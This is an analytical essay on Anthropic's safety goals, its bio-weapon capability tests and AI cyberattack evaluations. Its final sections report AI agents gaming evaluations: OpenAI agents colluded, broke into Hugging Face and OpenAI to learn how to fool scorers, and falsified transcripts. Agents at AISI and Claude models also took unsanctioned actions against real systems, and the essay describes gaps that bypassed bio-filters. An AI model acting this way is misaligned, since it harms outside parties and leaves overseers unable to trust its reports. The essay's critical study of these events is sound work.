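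Anthropic may well have met the September deadline, which applied only to the inventory and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, not to the physical controls in the wider project. But the entry confirms only the inventory and gives no costs or timelines. The archive lists the goal's status as "Completed", and the word "broadly" and the missing controls appear only in the update further down.

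Anthropic had doubted in May that isolated networks were feasible in the near term, but it now planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Although this step is narrower than isolating its whole research operation, it suggests that the company learned something from the project.

The signing project produced a working prototype and led Anthropic to sign all the text its models generate internally. The signing had already caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic renamed the project "inference verification" because it thought "provable inference" implied too narrow a method. The new name also implies a weaker guarantee, and Anthropic did not explain how strong the prototype's guarantee is.

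The alignment goal had more mixed results. Anthropic kept the public Constitution up to date and assessed its models against it. It also used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which it had been only moderately confident of managing. But it tested its safety arguments against deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed; a later check flagged nothing.

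A clean result like this could mean that the data were fine or that the check was weak. If a perfect checker found no problems in 1,000 randomly chosen examples, readers could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of all examples were bad. If the checker caught only half of the bad examples, that limit would double to about 0.6 percent. Readers cannot do this calculation because Anthropic did not publish its sample sizes or the checker's success rate on known problems.

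Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most useful. Its policy still lists alignment assessments among the planned measures for models that can automate AI research, and Anthropic still promises to publish new versions of the Constitution within 90 days. But alignment is now the only one of the Roadmap's four areas without a dated goal, which is odd given that Anthropic considers models that can automate AI research plausible as early as 2027.

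The remaining October changes expanded the Roadmap. Anthropic added the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platforms to its broad security goal. It will count that goal as met when it completes a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. It also set two policy goals. One is to propose, by December 15, 2026, how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies.

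The second policy goal, due January 15, 2027, concerns the speed of AI development. Anthropic worries that AI systems that automate AI research could make progress too fast for governments and safety measures to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published in November, addresses the same concern and proposes principles for legislation. For the Roadmap goal, Anthropic will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, so, as with the data-retention goal, it can fail only by publishing nothing.

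Two of the original goals have never appeared in the log. The first is a system that can investigate attacks across many users with little or no human help, and the second is a set of central records of all Anthropic's critical AI development that AI can search for threats. Both were due on January 1, 2027, less than six weeks after November 24. Since the log records only results and changes, readers cannot tell whether work on them is on schedule.

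### Twenty-four comparisons

The red-teaming goal had the clearest test. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards, and hundreds of people had taken part. It wanted an internal method that could match or exceed the participants' collective ability to get past its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The test, to be assessed in a report, was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

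Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11, 2026. Eight questions from the bounties and three generations of classifiers gave 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied it in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. Anthropic met the goal almost three months early.

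Luck cannot plausibly explain the result. If the system and the best human were equally good, each untied comparison would be a coin toss, and 23 wins out of 23 would happen about once in eight million tries. The comparisons were not fully independent, because they reused the same eight questions against all three generations of classifiers. Even if each question counted only once, the probability of eight wins in a row would be 1 in 256.

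The scoring is more open to doubt. Anthropic built the system, chose the comparison and judged the winner. In its log entry, it does not explain what made one submission better than another, or whether the graders knew which submissions came from people. It also does not say how many people attempted these eight questions, or whether the system had more attempts or more information about the classifiers than they did. Any of these could have skewed the result, much as the number of attempts affected the invented Larkfield model's score.

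Beating the best human on each question is also different from beating all the humans together. Suppose the bounty participants found 40 separate weaknesses, while the system found ten, including the most serious one for each question. The system would win every comparison, yet a company that fixed only what the system found would leave at least 30 known weaknesses unfixed. Anthropic concluded that the system's findings were more substantial in aggregate, as the goal required, but it published only the results for the best entries.

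The results also don't show how well the classifiers work. A system that beats every human might have found serious gaps in all three generations or only minor ones in the newest. Readers would learn more about safety if Anthropic reported whether each generation was harder to defeat than the one before.

Anthropic has good reason to keep the successful attacks secret, since they could help someone get dangerous information from a model. That reason does not apply to the scoring rules, the number of attempts on each side or the number of distinct weaknesses. The company could include these in the more detailed blog post it promised in October. It could also let an outside expert rescore a random sample of the entries in confidence, without telling the expert which came from the system.

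### Who grades the goals

Anthropic itself graded all seven of the goals it closed. GovAI had warned in its analysis of version 3.0 that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. Of the six goals Anthropic judged complete, only the policy roadmap required it to publish the finished work. For the other five, outsiders have to trust short descriptions of an internal report, security projects and a contest they did not see.

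The log has some protection against false entries. Every full-time employee can read the complete Roadmap, so the people who did the work can compare it with the company's public claims. Anthropic's policy promises updates on whether the company achieves its goals, and employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to someone other than the officer in charge of it. The company also says it will not use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These protections would help most against an outright lie, because an employee who merely thought "broadly achieved" was too generous would have little to report.

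GovAI suggested that Anthropic could give the goals more weight by committing to a minimum number of staff or amount of funding for them. With such a commitment, readers could have seen in May how much work the company had moved from the delayed project to the broader one.

Anthropic also publishes an annual self-assessment, the *Public Benefit Report*, which covers its progress toward its charter. In the foreword to the first edition (Anthropic, 2026), co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The report ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also receives the full Roadmap and could comment on the log in the same way.

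### The lapses of October 2024

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic had already publicly listed four ways in which it had fallen short. The first two were the late evaluations and weak elicitation described earlier. Third, it had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the rules required an update. Fourth, its tests in one area were not designed to show a required safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms.

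Anthropic responded to the elicitation problem by tracking such gaps systematically. It responded to the other three by changing the policy. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the rule on changing tests and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic had reasons for each change. For example, its teams had been rushing to test frequently at the expense of quality, and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. But when a company relaxes rules it has broken, it will also have fewer breaches to report the next time.

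The Roadmap improves on the 2024 list by giving earlier notice. Anthropic announced the security delay before the deadline had passed, but it disclosed the 2024 lapses together in a review of the year. The archive also preserves the old wording, so readers can see exactly what changed.

The 2024 list was stricter in another respect, because the first policy set requirements rather than goals. Finishing an evaluation three days late therefore counted as a failure. When Anthropic moved a security target by 138 days in 2026, the change counted only as a revision to a goal. Anthropic also retired the alignment goal after doing less testing than it had intended, and none of the twelve log entries describes a goal as missed.

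The current policy requires Anthropic to discuss such misses in its risk reports. The last report came out in August, before the alignment goal's deadline, and the next is due by February 2027. Anthropic will then have to decide whether it missed that goal, which it retired after the deadline with part of the work unfinished.

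## Tests for help with chemical and biological weapons

The goals in Anthropic's log concern the company's precautions, and how strong those need to be depends on what its models can do. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judges this with seven kinds of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) gives the results for one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to the public and blocks risky biology requests. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but relaxes some of the blocks for vetted users. Anthropic concluded that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

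### Two threats, two thresholds

Making a weapon capable of mass harm takes a long series of steps, many of them difficult and prone to failure. Anthropic therefore focuses more on whether a model could help someone through the whole series than on any single dangerous answer. Version 3.4 of its policy sets one threshold for known weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2).

| | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
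|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
| What the model provides | Significant help in obtaining and using a weapon | A working substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Consequences like those of COVID-19, or worse |
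| Planned safeguards | ASL-3 | At least ASL-3, covering more uses, plus advice to policymakers on early detection |
| Judgement on Mythos 5.1 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |

A footnote to CB-2 suggests comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, much as OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools of 2021. Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide gradual change, and a fixed date avoids this problem.

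Anthropic's August risk report also roughly estimated the threat from novel weapons. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company gave each hostile group or state a 1 to 10 percent chance of trying to build such a weapon, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and each finished weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. The total range thezvi quotes, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is exactly ten times higher, which suggests that Anthropic assumed about ten such groups. thezvi considers several of the inputs too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. Capability tests mainly inform the estimate of whether an attempt would succeed.

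### What each kind of test adds

Nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon, so each test stands in for part of the work.

Knowledge questions are the cheapest tests to run. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the research group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, uses multiple-choice questions, many of which require reading an image. Experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic considers any model that matches them notably capable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. The test is quick to repeat on every model, but choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than noticing, unprompted, that an experiment has gone wrong.

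In agentic tasks, the model works through many steps with software tools. Unlike a quiz, these tasks show whether a model can keep a long plan coherent, but the results depend heavily on the grader. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the pass mark of 0.80. In another task, the model tries to get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. Mythos 5.1 succeeded for one of ten targets, and even the lower level of concern requires all ten. This result is less reassuring than it looks because the automatic grader can reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not work. Anthropic plans to drop the task for this reason.

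To test whether a model could help create novel weapons, Anthropic uses two tasks from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. The data for these tasks are unpublished, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. In the first task, the model studies measurements of unfamiliar RNA sequences, predicts how other sequences will perform and designs better ones. Since 2018, Dyno has given this task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic set one threshold at their 75th percentile and a second at the best human score. Mythos 5.1's average over eight attempts passed the first threshold for both prediction and design, and one attempt beat the best human at prediction. The second task, on a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapies, has no human baseline, but the model beat a simple use of an existing protein-prediction program.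 Anthropic says both skills are necessary for designing new biological agents but insufficient on their own.

Tests that ask for long written plans, graded by experts, come closer to real research. In one exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours to devise a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant diseases. Their teams scored slightly higher than the other three, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best of the other three teams beat one of the plant disease specialists' teams on every measure.

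Anthropic interprets this as evidence that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise. Five teams are too few to be sure, because even if the specialists had taken the top two places, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. Every team had the model, so the exercise could not show how much it helped. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without it, but nobody tested this.

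In expert red-teaming, specialists in defense against chemical and biological weapons try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, then rate how much it helped, from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. A 4 means insights that few experts in the world could provide, and nobody has yet given any model that score. The biologists' median was 2, for specific help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists gave the model a 3, level with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0, which shows how much these ratings depend on who gives them.

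The written comments may be more informative than the scores. The experts found numbers that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others that were guesses. The model assured users that practical obstacles did not matter, then readily revised its plan when challenged. Less knowledgeable users tended to leave such errors in their plans. Anthropic also gave a similar assignment to its own science fellows for the first time, and graders rated the fellows' plans only marginally feasible.

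### Getting the model's best performance

Poor elicitation is a particular risk in weapons tests because models usually refuse to help, and a grader may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version of the model, without training against harmful answers, for its red-teaming and its tests on known weapons. The red-teamers could also use extended reasoning, web search and research tools.

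The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, although Anthropic doubts that this affected the conclusions. It was also an earlier snapshot of the model, and Anthropic suspects that its judgement was somewhat worse than the final version's. The company had concluded that the model was below CB-2 partly because the model showed poor judgement. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but says the difference modestly reduces its confidence.

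Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure of the RNA task when it had more time and earlier attempts to study. In the standard version, it had two hours of computing and a budget of one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In the second version, Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports by an earlier model. A persistent user could also learn from failed attempts, so the longer version may be more realistic. But its results can't be compared with the human scores, because the human participants had two to three hours and no earlier attempts to study.

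### Ruling a danger out or in

A developer can rule out a capability with a test that any dangerous model would almost certainly pass. A model that fails is probably not dangerous, but the developer learns much less from a pass, because many harmless models would pass too.

Suppose 99 percent of dangerous models pass an easy quiz, but so do 60 percent of harmless ones, and the developer initially thinks a new model is equally likely to be either. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous drops from 50 to about 2 percent. If it passes, the probability rises only to 62 percent. A hard test is more informative when a model passes. If half of dangerous models pass it and only 2 percent of harmless ones do, a pass raises the probability to 96 percent, while a failure lowers it only to 34 percent.

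Weak elicitation undermines the easy quiz the most. If refusals or poor prompts caused 30 percent of dangerous models to fail it, a model that failed would still have a 43 percent probability of being dangerous, so the quiz would be almost useless for ruling out danger.

Anthropic's quick biology tests were mostly easy, so models that passed them entered a "zone of ambiguity". The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed CB-1, but applies the safeguards anyway. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has put less weight on such yes-or-no findings and more on overall risk since version 3.0 of its policy. This is reasonable when a mistaken "no" could do far more harm than unnecessary filters, but it also means that Anthropic can treat a threshold as crossed without having shown that it was.

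### Comparing people with and without the model

The most direct way to show that a model is dangerous is a controlled trial, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. The uplift ratio is the first group's success rate divided by the second's.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of biology tasks, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). If the internet-only group had answered 10 percent correctly, the group with models would have answered about 42 percent correctly, with an interval of 26 to 69 percent. Novices with models also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets the experts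 attempted.

The models alone often did even better than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. A more skilled user might gain more than they did. But the tasks were done on a computer, and a person who does well on them may still fail at laboratory work.

A ratio also doesn't show the starting point. An increase from 1 to 4 percent and one from 20 to 80 percent both give a ratio of 4. thezvi reports that Anthropic's August report cited a study of 2025 models with an uplift of 1.42 times. A figure of that size doesn't worry him much, because he says AI speeds up almost all mental work. A tenfold gain would worry him more, and a model that let people do things they otherwise couldn't do at all would worry him most.

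In that last case the ratio is undefined, because its denominator is zero. Suppose nobody in a control group of 50 succeeds and three of 50 people with the model do. If the model made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the group with the model by chance about 12 percent of the time. Trials of rare successes therefore need many participants, which makes them slow and expensive.

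Laboratory trials are even slower. Before 2026, the few public studies of novices doing hands-on work were either short or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) was the largest public randomized trial of its kind, and its researchers registered their analysis plan before learning who had used a model. It tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026. Mythos Preview followed in April, Mythos 5 in June, and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later. At this pace, two newer models could easily be released before a six-month trial finishes.

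The delay matters more when a trial's result is reassuring, because that result applies only to the model tested and soon goes out of date. If a trial shows that a model gives dangerous help, a stronger successor with the same safeguards probably does too.

Anthropic's policy of skipping uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier is sensible if the last trial was recent and the new model is only slightly better. Anthropic's April card lists two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. The September card mentions uplift trials among its evidence but gives no results for a group without the model.

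### The judgement on novel weapons

Mythos 5.1 did well on most of the automated tests, so Anthropic based its conclusion about CB-2 mainly on what people had noticed while using the model. The model rarely produced new ideas. It accepted the user's framing of a problem even when it was poor, sometimes misreported the findings of published papers, and wrote laboratory plans that ignored limits on space or staff. Better prompting reduced some of these faults, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

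These are plausible reasons to think the model cannot replace a world-leading specialist, but they are harder for an outsider to check than a score, and a few weeks of software improvements could weaken some of them. The crop-disease exercise also complicates the point about originality, because a generalist team received the highest mark for innovation. The idea may have come from the biologist, but the published results do not show whether it did.

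*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on LessWrong in September, warns that testing at this level will probably be too shallow for stronger models, especially as developers have less time to test before release. It urges Anthropic to work with outsiders on new CB-2 tests, expand its studies with people and commission independent risk assessments. I would prioritize the studies with people, because the CB-2 decision now depends on a few teams and reviewers.

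### A reworded threshold

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic changed the definition of its CB-2 threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold previously covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says in its changelog that the new wording better tracks the threat the company is concerned about.

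Two weeks later, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 was below CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift" well-resourced threat actors. Under the old wording, that admission would have made it very hard to argue that the model was below CB-2. A reader who saw only a series of models marked "below CB-2" would not know that the threshold had become harder to reach.

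There is a good case for the new definition. The old one was loose enough to include a search engine, which can significantly help a biologist. The new one specifies what sort of team gets the help, which expert the model replaces and what the world would look like without the model. It also fits the red-teaming scale better, because the old wording could arguably cover a score of 2, for saving an expert meaningful time, while the new wording requires something close to a 4.

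The rewording also made little difference to the filters. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 wider biology safeguards than its weaker models, although neither Mythos model had officially crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks. The public version passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, Opus 5, so it was not yet usable for professional biology research.

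The definition could matter more for security against theft. For models past CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect weights roughly to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, though it does not promise to do so alone. In its risk reports, Anthropic must discuss which thresholds its models have crossed and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching recommendations, so it has less to explain with Mythos 5 below the threshold. thezvi objects that Anthropic's weights still have only ASL-3 protection, which is not designed to stop nation-states.

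Anthropic could have kept the record comparable by judging Mythos 5 against both definitions. It did something similar when it updated the software for the Virology Capabilities Test, publishing scores from both the old and new versions. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, and readers can see from the reversal that a gap of three or four points means little.

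### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's August report also disclosed a failure that these tests could not have revealed. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and talk with Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the relatively unskilled people CB-1 is about.

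A flag intended for internal use caused the gap by switching off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. The gap began in the same month that Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic could have measured the model's abilities perfectly and still misjudged who could use them without a filter.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That conclusion depends on how many dangerous transcripts Sonnet 5 missed. Staff could have estimated that number by also reading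 a random sample of the transcripts it had not flagged.

Anthropic learned of a smaller failure in April 2026, when an outsider reported that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was available this way for about two weeks without the biological filters. Anthropic closed the route the day it received the tip. thezvi concludes that someone who gets past a classifier may well have used access it didn't cover, without needing a clever jailbreak.

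Anthropic's first risk report came out in February, while the gap was open, and did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". *CB Threat Models*, another outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that in April Anthropic still called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now believes that other such gaps are more likely than it had thought. Finding them would require access to the systems that determine which traffic the filters cover, and none of the seven kinds of test examines those systems.

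## Cyberattack tests and the break-ins they led to

A realistic cyberattack test requires a model to break into working computers, whereas in a biology test the model writes an answer or a plan that nobody carries out. Testers try to isolate the computers used in cyberattack tests, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026.

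### From puzzles to company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI grades these tasks by the skill they require, from that of a data analyst with little security knowledge to that of an expert. Success at the apprentice level rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at this level 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's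 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Each of these puzzles tests one skill, but an attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Since AISI had planned the route, it could give models credit for partial progress. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

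The early tests soon became too easy for the newest models. By mid-May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview had also solved a range that imitates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI had been using its shorter tasks to estimate a "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a human expert needs) that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the longest tasks, even with a cap on how much text they could process. Without the cap, their success rates would have been too high for AISI to estimate a horizon reliably.

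### Twelve runs on one hardened network

AISI spent five months on its hardest range so far, Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated company | Small and weakly defended | Conducts sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains |
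| Route to the goal | Planted by AISI, 32 steps | None planted |
| Automated defenses | Few | Protection software on machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators |
| Defenders who respond to an attack | None | None |
| First models to solve it | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the test's goal, administrative control of the research domain, in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated infrastructure problem cut another short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18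 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would beat this range at least 78 percent of the time. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. The perfect score could be due to a single serious weakness that the network's builders had missed, or to a model that can beat almost any network. AISI's description of how the models worked makes broad ability more plausible than the score alone does. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

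A setup error made the task easier than AISI intended. The models should have had to take over outward-facing machines before they could reach the protected internal systems. A fault in the range's router let them reach those systems from the start, though they still had no login credentials. The result therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, but not whether they could have got in unaided. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI will test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

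AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The network had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. Some of these conditions helped the models, but a tidy new network can be harder to attack than a real one. Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

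The most important thing missing was a security team. Automated software protected individual machines, but no human or AI was watching for alarms and responding to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh warning that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

Speed would also matter against a defending team. If the team had a 10 percent chance each hour of noticing the intruder and throwing it out, an attack of 42.6 hours would succeed about 1 percent of the time, one of 15.4 hours about 20 percent, and one of 5.3 hours about 57 percent. The two Astra models look equally capable on the undefended range, but GPT-6.2 Astra would be more than 17 times as likely to get past this hypothetical team. A model that tried to work quietly might do even better. Zero Energy could not measure how quietly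 the models can work, because nobody responded to alarms and the models had little reason to avoid setting them off.

### Support for the Critical rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyberattacks at its launch, two weeks before AISI published its results. As with GPT-6 Astra in September, the rating meant the model could attack "many well-defended systems" on its own, as *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) puts it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI concluded its results support the rating for both Astra models. The results most strongly support the claim that the models can attack on their own, since no human helped and AISI had planted no route. They give weaker support for "many" and "well-defended", because AISI tested one network with no defenders.

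Another outside evaluator, Irregular, has tested the models on a wider range of real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what a model finds difficult. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these real systems, but it still failed most of the harder challenges. OpenAI must decide whether that counts as "many" systems.

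OpenAI's own scores for GPT-6 Astra were 100 percent on a test called ExploitBench but only 39 percent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen the older ones in training. Either way, if a tracker published only the first score, readers could conclude that the model had mastered the skill being tested.

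AISI's finding is more independent than these scores because OpenAI did not choose the test, run it or decide what to publish about it. AISI has no model to sell, and it expects to test other developers' models too. It can also reach conclusions that a developer would not. In its September safety overview, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. On September 28, AISI announced that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings could be correct, since the tasks were different, but someone who read only OpenAI's overview would not have learned about AISI's finding.

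AISI still depends on voluntary agreements with the companies for access, Shepparton News notes. It tested the Astra models without safeguards, so it did not measure how much of their ability the public could use. OpenAI reports that in its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made five would have a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once, though OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse.

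### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents (models working on their own with software tools) on ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents communicated this way, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained access to its servers on July 11.

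*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the attack to the agents' search for ways to cheat. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and less to steal answers. They recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway.

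OpenAI investigated the incident and also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at the company, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI described part of the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, before the full reports came out. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* dates those reports to August 26, more than six weeks after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. Platformer says the outside investigation found more agents and more message boards than anyone had previously reported.

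The terms of access limited what the outside investigators could establish. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although the investigators stated that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The investigators therefore gave an independent account of what the agents did, but did not assess how quickly OpenAI noticed the attack or how well it responded.

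The investigators also found that the agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false records of some actions. The observed changes were small, but an auditor who relied on such logs would have to check them against records the agents could not alter.

Another break-in followed on July 19, at OpenAI itself. Five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

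### Incidents at AISI and Anthropic

From July 25 to 28, agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests tried to attack real people and organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and that AISI began investigating within an hour. AISI disclosed the incident on August 4. The agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

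Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safeguards, but had not told them what they were forbidden to do online. AISI stopped the tests the same day. On October 1 it described changes to its security, and on October 23 it published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

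Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to conceal anything.

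These failures may need different remedies. Clear, reliable signs of where a test ends could help keep a model from mistaking a real company for a simulated one. They would be less useful for OpenAI's agents, which recognized that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway.

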